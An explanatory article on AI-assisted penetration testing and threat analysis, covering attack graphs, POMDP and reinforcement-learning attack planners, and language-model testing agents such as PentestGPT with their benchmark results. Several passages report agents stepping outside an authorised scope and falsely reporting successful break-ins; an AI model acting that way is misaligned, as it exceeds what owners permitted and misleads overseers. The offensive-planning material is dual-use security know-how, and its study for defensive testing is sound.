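# AI-assisted penetration testing and threat analysis

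## What penetration testing and threat analysis involve

In penetration testing, the owner of a computer system authorises people to attack it, within agreed limits, to find and demonstrate its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Threat analysis means finding out who might attack a system, how they would do it and whether they are doing it now. Both fields have relied on automated tools for decades, and people in both now give some of the work to machine-learning systems, especially language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

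*CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about its testing scheme for public bodies, compares a penetration test to a health check that finds high blood pressure while there is time to treat it. The two have a similar purpose, but a penetration test is riskier because testers often launch real attacks on real systems. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that even experienced testers cannot rule out damage.

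Testers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, configuration or design that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it.

### How a test differs from a scan, an exercise and a crime

A vulnerability scanner is a program that identifies the software on each machine in a network and checks it against a database of known flaws. It is fast, but it finds only possible flaws. Scarfone and colleagues say a skilled person should read the output, because scanners report many false positives (vulnerabilities that are not real) and misjudge some of the real ones. For example, a scanner may rate a file server a moderate risk because it would send passwords unencrypted, even though the organisation uses it only to share public files and no passwords are involved. Scanners also miss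 cases where several flaws, each rated minor, together let an attacker in. A penetration tester exploits the flaws, singly and in combination, to confirm that they are real and find out how far an attacker could get with them.

In a red-team exercise, testers imitate a particular adversary, usually without telling the staff who guard the system, and the organisation learns whether those staff notice. The closest equivalent in the NIST guide is covert testing, which senior management approves without the IT staff's knowledge. It finds fewer vulnerabilities than an open test because the team takes the easiest way in and then sees how much harm it could do from there. It also costs more because the testers have to work slowly to avoid detection, but it gives the organisation a fair picture of its security on an ordinary day.

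A penetration tester uses the same techniques and sends the same traffic as an intruder. Under laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act, whether this is a crime depends on whether the person had permission. The permission is a document that sets the scope, meaning the systems and actions the owner has authorised. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that it list the authorised systems by network address, list the systems that are off limits (their example is a payroll database), and state which actions are forbidden. If part of the network belongs to someone else, that owner usually has to consent in writing too.

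Many tests also have rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties settle before a test starts. These rules allow testers to do things that the organisation's own policies forbid. NIST also tells testers to check who owns the internet addresses on their list before they begin, because a mistyped address could direct the attack at someone else's system.

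### Scanners, classifiers and agents

A scanner follows a script. Its makers decided in advance what it checks, and it recognises nothing new until someone updates its database.

A classifier is built with machine learning. People collect examples, such as a hundred thousand emails or network connections, and label each one harmless or malicious. A training procedure then adjusts a statistical model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new example, the classifier returns only a label or a score. It may recognise an attack that nobody wrote a rule for, provided the attack resembles something in the training data.

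A language-model agent chooses its own next step. It combines a language model, trained on very large amounts of text and code to generate similar text and code, with software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools and memory, and sometimes divides the work among several copies of it. Once someone states a goal, the model names an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to choose another action. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or the budget runs out. An agent can therefore follow up an unexpected result, which a scanner cannot, but it is also harder to predict. It may misread a result, report a break-in that never happened, or take a step outside the scope because it looked useful.

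People often combine these tools. For example, an agent can run a scanner, and a classifier can monitor the agent. Developers use safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules to restrict what a model will do for a user. They have less control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A system that finds a way into a network for its owner could do the same for an attacker, a property called dual use. People disagree about who should have access to the strongest models.

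### A clinic and its threat model

A hypothetical clinic has an appointment booking site that anyone on the internet can reach, and it keeps patients' medical records on a server inside the building. The site connects to the server to check patients' names and dates of birth.

The clinic starts with a threat model, a structured account of what a system must protect, from whom, and how an attacker could get at it. The manager and an IT contractor write down that the records must stay private and available. They consider a nosy employee the most likely threat, followed by a ransom gang, with a foreign intelligence service much less likely than either. The obvious route for an outside attacker is through the booking site and along the connection. A language model could draft most of this from a description of the network, and might list a route that the contractor forgot. Someone would have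 to tell the model that the clinic can manage for a day without bookings but not for an hour without allergy records, and the manager would still have to decide which risks to accept.

Threat intelligence, which is collected and analysed information about attackers and their methods, reduces the guesswork in the threat model. Much of it uses the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes tactics, an attacker's reasons for an action, from techniques, the ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker whose tactic is to get passwords might use the technique of copying them from a machine that stores them.

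MITRE began the catalogue in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders already inside company networks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company systems as of October 2026. The catalogue's recorded campaigns now include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Because the material comes mainly from published reports, the catalogue covers attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, and MITRE admits that it cannot include all of those.

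The clinic also needs to know about flaws in the software it has bought. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities is called CVE, and each entry is also called a CVE. The catalogue has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, so professionals can make sure they are discussing the same flaw, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. On the program's twenty-fifth anniversary, more than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries were assigning entries.

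No clinic could read every software vulnerability that is published. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, and that this share has held steady. Google's threat intelligence group saw monthly disclosures rise from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. It counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). VulnCheck's share would come to well over a thousand exploited vulnerabilities for the year, so the two firms must be counting exploitation differently.

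On either count, the clinic can leave most entries for later if it knows which ones. Triage means sorting reports or alerts by whether they are real and how urgent they are. A model could compare the clinic's list of software with the new entries every night, but the contractor would still decide which update justifies taking the booking site down.

No catalogue lists the flaws in the booking site itself, because a local firm wrote it for this clinic alone. The clinic needs a penetration test to find them.

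### The clinic's test

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers return from attack to discovery because they can see more of the network from each machine they get into.

The clinic and the testers first agree the scope. It includes the booking site and the records server. It excludes the heart monitors, which share the network, and anything that belongs to the hosting company until that company consents. The clinic sets up copies of both systems and fills them with invented patients. *How to do penetration tests*, a British ministry's checklist, recommends a separate test environment, temporary accounts and a named technician whom the testers can contact. The plan also has to specify whether the testers stop if they find a real intruder, and who may tell them to start again. A model could draft all this and notice an address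 listed as both in and out of scope, but only a system's owner can give permission to test it.

The next step is reconnaissance, which means learning about the target. Testers search the clinic's public web pages for useful information and find out which machines respond and what software they run. Scanning programs have long been used to check the machines. Language models are a newer way to search the web pages, where a person would have to read hundreds of dull pages to find a few useful lines.

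Then the testers look for weaknesses. A scanner reports that the web server lacks an update. A tester who tries out the booking form notices that it lets one patient see another's appointments. No scanner's database lists this flaw, because recognizing it requires understanding what the site is for. An AI agent can also check the pages and code for flaws of this kind. This is probably the stage where agents differ most from older tools.

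To demonstrate a weakness, a tester exploits it once, on an invented patient, and keeps the evidence. A failed attempt may mean that the finding was a false positive, or that the flaw is real but harder to exploit than it looked. An AI agent can make the attempt instead, but systems can break at this stage, so a person still has to approve the risky steps and stop the test if necessary. The guide suggests planning tests to stop just before an action that would cause damage.

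The testers next try to move from the booking site to the records server, using the connection that the threat model identified. This takes a long series of steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. An agent has to remember what it has found on each machine. It also has to check each new machine against the scope, since the heart monitors may now be within reach.

The testers' report describes each vulnerability, rates its risk and recommends a fix. Scarfone and colleagues also ask for root causes, which often lie in how an organisation works. For example, a clinic may have missed an update because nobody there is responsible for updates. A language model can write such a report in minutes, but a wrong finding will read as well as a correct one, so a tester has to check every finding against the evidence.

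Cleanup is the last stage. The testers remove any tools and files they installed, and the clinic closes the temporary accounts and withdraws any exceptions it made to let the testers through. If an agent did the work, a complete log of its actions is the only reliable way to know what needs to be removed.

According to the guide, testing once a year may be enough, because tests are expensive and can endanger working systems. Models could lower the cost, much of which is skilled labour, but they don't by themselves reduce the danger.

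### Monitoring

Detection is the search for signs of an attack that is under way or has just happened. The clinic's machines keep logs, and monitoring software raises an alert when something in them looks wrong. If the booking site, which normally requests one patient file at a time, requests two thousand at three in the morning, a simple rule would catch it. A classifier trained on past logs might catch a slower theft. Either may also raise an alert about a new receptionist who works late, so somebody has to triage the alerts. An agent can gather the related log entries, look for the same address elsewhere and write a summary before the contractor starts investigating. Someone at the clinic who can see how patients would be affected should decide whether to disconnect the records server during surgery hours.

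Each of these activities informs the next. The testers targeted the connection between the two systems because of the threat model. The monitoring did not detect them there, so the clinic writes a new rule, perhaps with help from ATT&CK, which MITRE designed to show how to detect or stop the behaviour it lists. When the rule detects a real attempted attack, the clinic's account of it becomes threat intelligence for other clinics and a reason for the clinic to revise its own threat model.

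### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence on how much of this work an AI model can take over. A formal model represents the clinic as a diagram of machines, flaws and connections, and a program computes the possible attack routes through it. The program can find the shortest route, or check whether one repair would close them all, as long as the diagram is accurate.

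Laboratory tests measure what an AI system can do on machines that researchers have prepared. The smallest are capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable machine. The largest take place on a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines on which an attack can run from start to finish.

Human trials measure uplift, which is the difference between people's results on the same work with and without AI. Other comparisons test people directly against the AI. A high laboratory score does not establish how much a model helps people or how it compares with them. A model may do well alone but add little to what an expert achieves, or fail alone but save a beginner days of work.

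Field records come from real systems and include vulnerabilities that a program's maintainers confirmed, tests at working companies, and alerts that a security team investigated. They show how a tool performs outside the laboratory, though the company that sells the tool often keeps the record. Case reports describe single events, such as a criminal using a model or an agent going outside its scope. One well-documented case proves that such an event happens but cannot show how often, since nobody has a count of the attempts that failed or went unnoticed.

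## Attack planning in formal models and simulators

Well before language models could write commands, researchers wanted a program to choose a penetration tester's next step. To build one, they had to describe the network, the attacker's options and the goal in a form it could search.

### Attack graphs and classical planning

Phillips and Swiler introduced the attack graph in 1998, according to Hoffmann's survey *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015). Its points are states that an attacker can reach, and the lines between them are actions, usually exploits. For the clinic, "controls the booking site" would be one state and "controls the records server" another, and an exploit that works across the connection would join them. A chain of actions from the attacker's starting point to the goal is an attack path.

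Classical planning, an older branch of AI, can search for such paths. *SPEAR* (2025) defines a planning problem as ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is a set of facts that may be true or false, A is the set of actions, I is the initial state and G is the goal. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A typical exploit requires that the attacker controls one machine, that a second machine is connected to it, and that the second machine runs a particular version of some program. Its effect is that the attacker controls the second machine too. A plan is a sequence of actions that makes everything in G true.

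A planner can find combinations of flaws that nobody thought to write down. With attack trees, a related method, a person writes out the known attacks as a hierarchy and the software only calculates their costs and probabilities, so it cannot find new combinations.

The security company Core Security began selling a tool with a classical planner in 2010, and Hoffmann advised the company. The tool scans the network, picks the most plausible configuration of each machine and plans on that basis. The model assumes that the attacker knows every machine and connection, that the network doesn't change, and that the attacker never loses anything gained. Each exploit is a hop from one machine to the next. With a single target, planning then amounts to finding the shortest path through the network, where exploits that are slow or often fail count as longer hops.

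These assumptions make the search fast, and the tool's main use is to show security staff the worst problems in a large network. But if the planner finds no attack, the network may still be unsafe, because the model only approximates it.

### Planning when the target is uncertain

Real attackers don't know what software every machine runs. The network's owner often doesn't either, because users install and update programs themselves. In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) objected that scanning everything in advance takes time, creates a lot of traffic and still leaves some doubt. They wanted a program that would scan only when the result could change what it did next.

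They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process, each action leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward, and the aim is to maximize the total reward. In a POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the true state and has to infer it from clues. The table shows what each component stands for, with values from the paper's example of an attack on a single machine.

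| Component | In a penetration test | In the one-machine example |
|---|---|---|
| States | What the attacker controls or can reach, and what software each machine runs | 20: machine controlled, attack abandoned, and 18 possible configurations |
| Actions | Scans, exploits and giving up | Two scans, two exploits, giving up |
| Transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′) | The chance that action a turns state s into state s′ | An exploit always works on a suitable configuration and never on any other |
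| Observations, with probabilities O(s′, a, o) | What the attacker sees, and the chance of seeing o when action a leads to state s′ | A program responds or doesn't; an exploit succeeds or fails |
| Rewards | The value of a machine gained, minus the action's cost in time and risk of detection | 100 for the machine, minus 10 for each scan or exploit |

The attacker in the example knows one exploit for each of two programs. Both exploits fail if a certain memory protection is on. At the last test, 30 days earlier, the protection was off and both programs were vulnerable, but the user may have changed any of this since. The planner therefore starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Given the estimated daily chance of each update, the protection has a more than 70% probability of being on.

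Suppose a scan shows that the first program is present. The second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, and it is worth trying. If the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails, the protection is probably on, and the second exploit's chance drops to about 5%. Its expected value is now 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so the best choice is to give up on this machine. A classical planner can't adapt to the failure in this way because it fixes its plan before the attack starts.

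Hoffmann also considered a simpler compromise, an ordinary Markov decision process in which each exploit has a fixed chance of success, say 0.3. Security companies already collect such statistics. But because the chance stays the same after a failure, the planner can repeat an exploit until it succeeds in the model, although an exploit that failed because the machine runs the wrong software would fail every time. Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each exploit only once per machine, but a failed exploit still doesn't change the estimated chances of similar ones.

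The full POMDP is more accurate, but its number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines. If each of M machines has C possible configurations, the network has on the order of C^M states, so ten machines with 20 configurations each would have about ten trillion. Sarraute and colleagues therefore divided the network into parts, solved a POMDP for one machine at a time and combined the answers. On networks of up to six machines, which they could also solve whole, this method lost about 2% of the attack's value on average and 14.1% at worst. With around 100 machines and 100 exploits, the method took less than 37 seconds.

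They left open whether this was more cost-effective than scanning everything and using a classical planner. The starting belief is another weak point, since somebody has to estimate how often users update their software. Two years later, Hoffmann still considered it a wide-open question where to get good starting probabilities.

### Learning by trial in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that led to more reward. It doesn't need to be given transition probabilities. Schwartz (2019), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, saw this as reinforcement learning's main advantage for security, because software and exploits change too fast for anyone to keep those probabilities accurate.

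Schwartz used Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action the program corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The number α sets the size of each correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

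This kind of learning takes a great many attempts. When Schwartz ran real software on virtual machines, a scan took about a quarter of a second and an exploit took three to five seconds. The Network Attack Simulator, which Schwartz built for the project, ran between 17,000 and 126,000 actions a second on a laptop because it only records who controls what.

For each machine, the learner's input shows whether the machine has been taken over, whether it is reachable, and whether each vulnerable service (a program that other machines can contact) is present, absent or unknown. The learner can scan a machine or try an exploit against one of its services. Its reward is the value of any machine it takes over minus the cost of the action. It receives the network layout at the start, but has to learn from failures what the firewalls block.

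One test network followed the layout that Sarraute and colleagues used. It had 16 machines and five kinds of vulnerable service. Two machines held sensitive documents, and an attacker had to take over at least three machines to reach both. Each of the two was worth 10 points, and every action deducted one point. An agent that chose actions at random finished within 500 actions in 40% of its runs, and its best run took 118 actions. After two minutes of training, a version of Q-learning with a neural network finished every run, the best in four actions.

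On a second layout, with all the machines at one site, a random agent succeeded 97% of the time. A success rate from a simulator therefore means little unless it is compared with a random agent's.

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a simulator in which the attacker has already broken into one machine. The attacker can see only what it discovers from the machines it controls. It can attack the machine it is on, attack another one remotely, or connect to one with stolen credentials. It earns a reward for each machine it takes over, based on that machine's value, so a database server counts for more than a test machine.

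In Microsoft's toy network, the best possible attack took about 20 actions. People needed about 50 on their first try, and a random agent took about 500. On a separate benchmark, some learning methods reached human level within 50 rounds, while others still performed poorly. Microsoft also trained an agent on a network of size 4, and it did very well on one of size 10. Both networks had the same structure, so this mainly tested whether the agent could handle a larger network.

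### Size, planted flaws and the real network

In Schwartz's simulator, the number of states grows roughly as 3 raised to the number of machines times the number of services, reaching about 10³⁸ for the 16-machine network. Two of the three learning methods got worse quickly beyond 18 machines. The third maintained its performance up to 33 machines but did worse than random choice at 43. The methods trained for only two minutes, so limited computing time probably explains some of the decline.

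Eight years after Schwartz's thesis, far more computing power had helped only partly. In *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the simulator to run up to 80 times as fast and trained agents on randomly generated networks. After a billion training steps on 40-machine networks, one method solved about 37% of the networks and another about 15%. They wrote that neither result amounted to a meaningful policy.

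The choice of training networks helped more. Agents that trained on sparsely connected networks did better even on dense ones, probably because they met short, easy attacks first. When the training networks were dense, agents did better if they trained on the ones where they still had most to learn. Agents that had a memory and trained this way solved over 90% of networks with 26 machines, compared with about 19% for agents that trained on randomly drawn networks.

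The second objection is that the simulator must already contain the vulnerabilities, and more computing power doesn't change that. In CyberBattleSim, someone defines each flaw in advance, including its preconditions, its chance of success and what the attacker gains, and no exploit code runs. Simon and colleagues generate only networks that an attacker can solve, and leave out individual CVEs and any response from defenders. An agent trained this way learns to put known exploits in a good order, but it could not discover that the clinic's booking form shows one patient another's appointments unless a programmer had added that flaw.

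Training in a simulator weakens the argument that reinforcement learning needs no model of what exploits do, because the simulator needs one even though the learner doesn't. By default, Schwartz gave each exploit a success chance of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, based on public ratings of attack complexity, and the agent can only relearn those numbers.

Microsoft acknowledged that CyberBattleSim was simplistic but saw some benefit in this, because the trained agents cannot be used against a real network. A rough model may also be good enough for the company's aim of studying how a network's layout affects an attacker's movement. CyberBattleSim's own defender could not learn, so *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) added one that could. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), all the defenders did much worse against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which reached more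 of its goals on average than the scripted attackers did.

The hardest problem is moving a policy from the simulator to a real network. *HARMer* (2020) notes that researchers had proposed many attack planners but tried few of them on a real network. *NASimEmu* (2023) describes a "reality gap" in which simulators are so abstract that their agents cannot run on real systems. It pairs a simulator with an emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines, and gives both the same interface so that an agent can move between them.

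Another approach is to train the agent in many different environments. *Mind the Gap* (2024) uses a language model to help generate these environments, and the agent practises adapting to new ones. The researchers tested the agent on virtual machines that had the same vulnerability as the training machine but different configurations. This is a fairly limited test of how the agent would perform on a company's network, where the vulnerabilities would differ as well.

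Policies often fail even when moved from one simulator to another. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained a policy that won 99.1% of its attacks in one simulator. It won 47.4% in a similar simulator after they matched the two simulators' states and actions by hand. A policy moved without the matching won 13.5%. In CyberBattleSim, which differs more, the policy won no attacks with hand matching alone because it stopped acting. When the researchers added a neural network that learned to align the two simulators' descriptions, the policy won all 20 attempts, although only on one chain-shaped simulated network.

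Saika and colleagues treat moving to a real network as the same problem, except that nobody fully knows the target. Their evidence for this step is thin so far. They found that a transferred policy chose a fairly similar mix of actions to a policy running on an emulator, but they did not report how often the transferred policy broke into the emulated machines. They also list several obstacles that don't appear in simulators, such as exploits that don't match the installed version and results that arrive late.

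### Joining planners with language models

Language models can read the untidy output of security tools and write specific commands, which the older planners could not do. Some researchers think using them also removes much of the need to model uncertainty. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) gives the example of a failed attack that locks an account or crashes a server. A rule-based system's record of the network is then wrong until a rule corrects it, whereas a language model can ignore the outdated part of its notes.

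In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents lost track of long plans, and they attributed much of this to forgetting earlier findings and repeating steps. Their system, CheckMate, uses a classical planner to keep a record of both. The planner lists the actions whose preconditions hold and picks one, a language-model agent carries it out, and a language model turns the output into new facts for the planner. Unlike older planners, it doesn't need a full description of the network at the start.

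Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on deliberately vulnerable systems from a public collection. Its success rate was more than 20% higher than that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the 2025 model Sonnet 4.5, and it took less than half the time and money. A stronger model might lose track less often and so gain less from a planner.

A planner also needs a record of each exploit's preconditions and effects, which most earlier projects wrote by hand. No team could do this for every newly published vulnerability. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to write the preconditions and effects from the published vulnerability descriptions. If the model gets a precondition wrong, the planner can still produce a logically valid plan that fails on the real machine, so someone has to check what the model wrote or test the plans.

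## Laboratory studies of language-model testing agents

Most published testing agents have no formal planner, so a language model chooses each step. Al-Sinani, Mitchell and Al-Hosni surveyed systems from late 2022 to early 2026 and described a shift from assistants that advised a human tester to agents that do some or all of the testing. Researchers have since tried to find out which parts of these agents matter and why they fail at long attacks.

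### The parts of an agent

An agent needs to plan, execute, remember and verify, though one language model may do several of these jobs. Wang and colleagues similarly divide agents into a planner, an executor and a "perceptor" that interprets the results.

Suppose an agent is testing the clinic's booking site. The planner keeps a list of possible routes to the records server and picks the next task, such as finding out what software the site runs. The executor turns the task into commands for a tool, runs them and gets back perhaps several hundred lines of output. The memory stores the useful parts, such as machines, software versions, passwords and failed attempts. The verifier checks whether the step worked, for example by confirming that the agent can now open an invented patient's record, and then the planner picks another task.

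The agent needs the memory because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and uses that text less reliably as the window fills. A faulty command from the executor usually produces an error message straight away, but a memory failure may not show until much later, when the agent reaches the records server and no longer has the password it found on the booking site. If the verifier fails, the agent may base the rest of its plan on a break-in that did not happen.

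### PentestGPT and its successors

PentestGPT, which its developers released in 2023 and published in 2024, is the usual starting point for this research. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes its three modules, each a separate session with a language model. The reasoning module kept a tree of tasks that recorded what the system had tried, what it had found and what to explore next. The generation module wrote commands for the next task. A person ran every command and passed the output back, and the parsing module shortened it.

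The developers tested PentestGPT on 13 practice machines with a total of 182 subtasks. It did better than language models used without its modules. The models were good at single subtasks, such as operating a tool or interpreting a result, but worse at keeping track of the whole test. The most frequent cause of failure was loss of earlier context.

PentestGPT now has two quite different successors. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PentestGPT v2, a single agent that runs its own commands. It has documented interfaces to 38 security tools and keeps its findings in a database outside the context window. Ordinary software maintains its tree of attack routes, whereas the original kept the tree as text that a language model rewrote.

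PentestGPT v2 also estimates how difficult each route is. The estimate combines the likely number of remaining steps, the strength of the evidence so far, how full the context window is, and the share of earlier attempts on that route that succeeded. If a route looks hard, the agent gathers more information, and if it still looks hard after several attempts, the agent drops it. The model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, but it ranked routes fairly well (a correlation of 0.71 with the true order), so the agent uses only the ranking.

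The project's maintainers documented the other successor in July 2026. Its supervisor model picks a task, and its executor model carries it out. An ordinary program between them checks the plan, enforces the scope and controls what enters the record. It accepts an observation only if the text exactly matches part of the real tool output. This prevents the models from inventing evidence, although they can still misread it.

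Lovelace and colleagues ran this version with Claude Opus 4.8 and the original with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on three practice machines. The newer system broke into all three on every attempt that counted. The original broke into only the easiest, and completed 7 to 9 of 14 subtasks in its runs on the other two. The model, the scaffold and the degree of autonomy all changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Each condition had only one to five runs, and published solutions to all three machines may have been in the models' training data.

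To avoid testing on machines with published solutions, Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2 in a live competition in 2025, with 13 new machines whose solutions were still secret. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, it solved 10 and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It solved all eight machines rated easy or medium, two of the three rated hard, and neither of the two in the highest difficulty category.

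### How agents fail

Before building PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues tested five older agents and read the records of 200 failed attempts. In 42% of those attempts, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, used one incorrectly or misread its output. When the researchers gave the original PentestGPT better tool documentation, its success rate on 104 short web tasks rose from 27% to 38%.

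In the other 58%, the agent had shown it could use its tools but managed the task poorly. Some agents forgot a password they had found earlier, and some committed to one route too soon and missed an easier one. Others kept gathering information and never attacked, or completed the separate stages but failed to connect them.

Failures that better tools would not have fixed became more common as tasks got longer. They made up 32% of failures on the web tasks, which usually took one to three steps, and 79% on GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines where an attack takes five to ten steps. Two researchers sorted the failures by judgment, so the exact shares are less certain than the difference between short and long tasks.

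Agents also report successes that didn't happen. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source agents on capture-the-flag tasks from the same web collection. Eight submitted a wrong answer at least once, often because they mistook other text for the hidden string. Switching to stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, didn't stop this. In a real penetration test, an agent that wrongly believed it had succeeded might stop before it had found a way in.

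Peng and colleagues also looked at a task that required combining several flaws. About 17% of attempts succeeded. In the rest, the agent either didn't find all the flaws or couldn't make them work together.

### Adding components one at a time

Deng and colleagues tested what each part of PentestGPT v2 contributed by starting with an agent that had only a command line and simple instructions, then adding the parts in turn. They used GPT-5.2 in its extended-reasoning mode throughout.

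| Configuration | Web tasks solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | GOAD machines taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool interfaces | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates and tree search as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the external memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools helped most on short tasks and made no difference on GOAD, where planning and memory each added one machine. This fits the researchers' account of the failures, though a gain of one machine is weak evidence. The researchers added the parts in only one order, so memory might have contributed more or less if they had added it first.

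The planning made PentestGPT v2 switch routes sooner. On the 13 practice machines, it took an average of 5.1 steps along a route before trying another, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. The one machine that v2 couldn't take over used a communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent dropped the correct route after three failures because its difficulty estimate can't distinguish a dead end from a problem that needs a new idea.

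In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested five added functions on three GPT-4 agents, AutoAttacker, the original PentestGPT and PenHeal. The functions were a shared memory, structured messages between modules, a check that blocks needless commands, replanning after failure, and real-time monitoring of network events. They report that every function helped every agent. Replanning helped AutoAttacker and PenHeal most, by 27 and 20 percentage points, and structured messages helped PentestGPT most, by 16. Without the monitoring, none of the agents could complete tasks that involved intercepting live traffic.

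The size of these gains is doubtful. For each of the three agents, the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Gains measured separately would normally overlap, since a shared memory and better messages prevent some of the same mistakes.

The starting scores are also odd. Plain GPT-4, without any of the agents' modules, scored 72.7%, its average over seven kinds of task. Averaging the same way gives about 46% for AutoAttacker, 69% for PentestGPT and 73% for PenHeal, but the paper lists their starting scores as 25.9%, 41.2% and 52.1%. Plain GPT-4's apparent lead over all three agents may therefore come from a difference in scoring.

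Lovelace and colleagues tested memory more directly and found no benefit. They gave both versions of PentestGPT an extra set of notes on what the agent had already examined. On the easiest machine, the notes nearly tripled the original version's reasoning time per cycle, from 99 to 287 seconds, without making it more successful. The newer version solved every machine with or without the notes. It never repeated an identical task on these machines, so it showed no forgetting that the notes could correct.

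The result from Lovelace and colleagues doesn't contradict the gain from memory in PentestGPT v2. They added notes to a system that already stored everything in a database, whereas Deng and colleagues compared an external memory with none.

Lovelace and colleagues ran the newer PentestGPT with Claude Opus 5 three times on a longer target. Each run reached its limit of 60 decisions without the agent getting into the machine, though forgetting was not the cause. The agent kept splitting the same two exposed services into smaller things to examine, creating more than 50 such tasks in each run. According to the final records, it created four tasks to exploit a flaw in one run and none in the other two. Three runs is a small sample, but the results suggest that an agent with a good memory can still plan badly.

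### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' ability to find a flaw separately from their ability to exploit it. An ordinary test doesn't show whether an agent that misses a flaw could have exploited it. The researchers set up 70 web systems with known vulnerabilities and asked each agent to name the right CVE. If an agent couldn't, they told it the answer and let it try the exploit.

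One study reports that agents exploited up to 90% of the vulnerabilities when they had accurate information, but identified only about 50% when they had to find them on their own. These figures come from different conditions, so the contrast is less sharp than it appears. The best of five agents exploited 90% of a set of 50 vulnerabilities when it also had a knowledge base of working exploits, and it identified 90% with the same help. Without the knowledge base, it identified 54% and exploited 66%.

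The other four agents had smaller gaps. Without the knowledge base, their identification and exploitation rates both ranged from 48% to 58%. With it, they identified 84% to 88% of the vulnerabilities but exploited 62% to 80%, so exploitation became the harder stage. Adding the knowledge base made more difference than separating the two stages.

Testing identification and exploitation separately revealed abilities that an ordinary test would miss. In 51 cases without the knowledge base, an agent failed to identify a vulnerability but exploited it once it knew the answer. However, the requirement to name the exact CVE is strict, because a human tester could find and demonstrate a flaw in the clinic's website without knowing the flaw's CVE number.

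Peng and colleagues found the opposite weakness in a task built around a known CVE. In about 57% of attempts, the agent identified the right CVE but couldn't produce a working exploit. Their results on knowledge bases were also less favourable. When they removed the knowledge bases from six agents, three did significantly better, with one rising from 42 points to 57. The material these agents looked up often didn't match the target and misled them. Peng and colleagues agree that material like the verified exploits for known vulnerabilities that Yu and colleagues supplied helps.

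### Long attacks

The largest recent review, from California State University, San Bernardino, covers 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. The reviewers found that agents handle separate stages of an attack but often fail when moving from one to the next (reported in Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*). The agents lose track of credentials (such as passwords), sessions (connections they have already logged in to) and routes between machines. They may also lose track of what they have permission to do, which could take them outside the scope of a real test.

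The agent often still has the information, but the information is out of date or attached to the wrong machine. The reviewers say that when agents fail to move through a network, the cause is usually an outdated picture of it. They recommend recording where each password came from and which systems the agent may try it on. They also warn against letting a model judge whether its own actions worked.

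The review cites two results that seem to conflict. On PentestEval, a benchmark that divides a penetration test into stages, 31% of attempts to run the whole test succeeded. Incalmo, a research system for attacking multi-machine networks, reached its targets in 37 of 40 test environments (92.5%).

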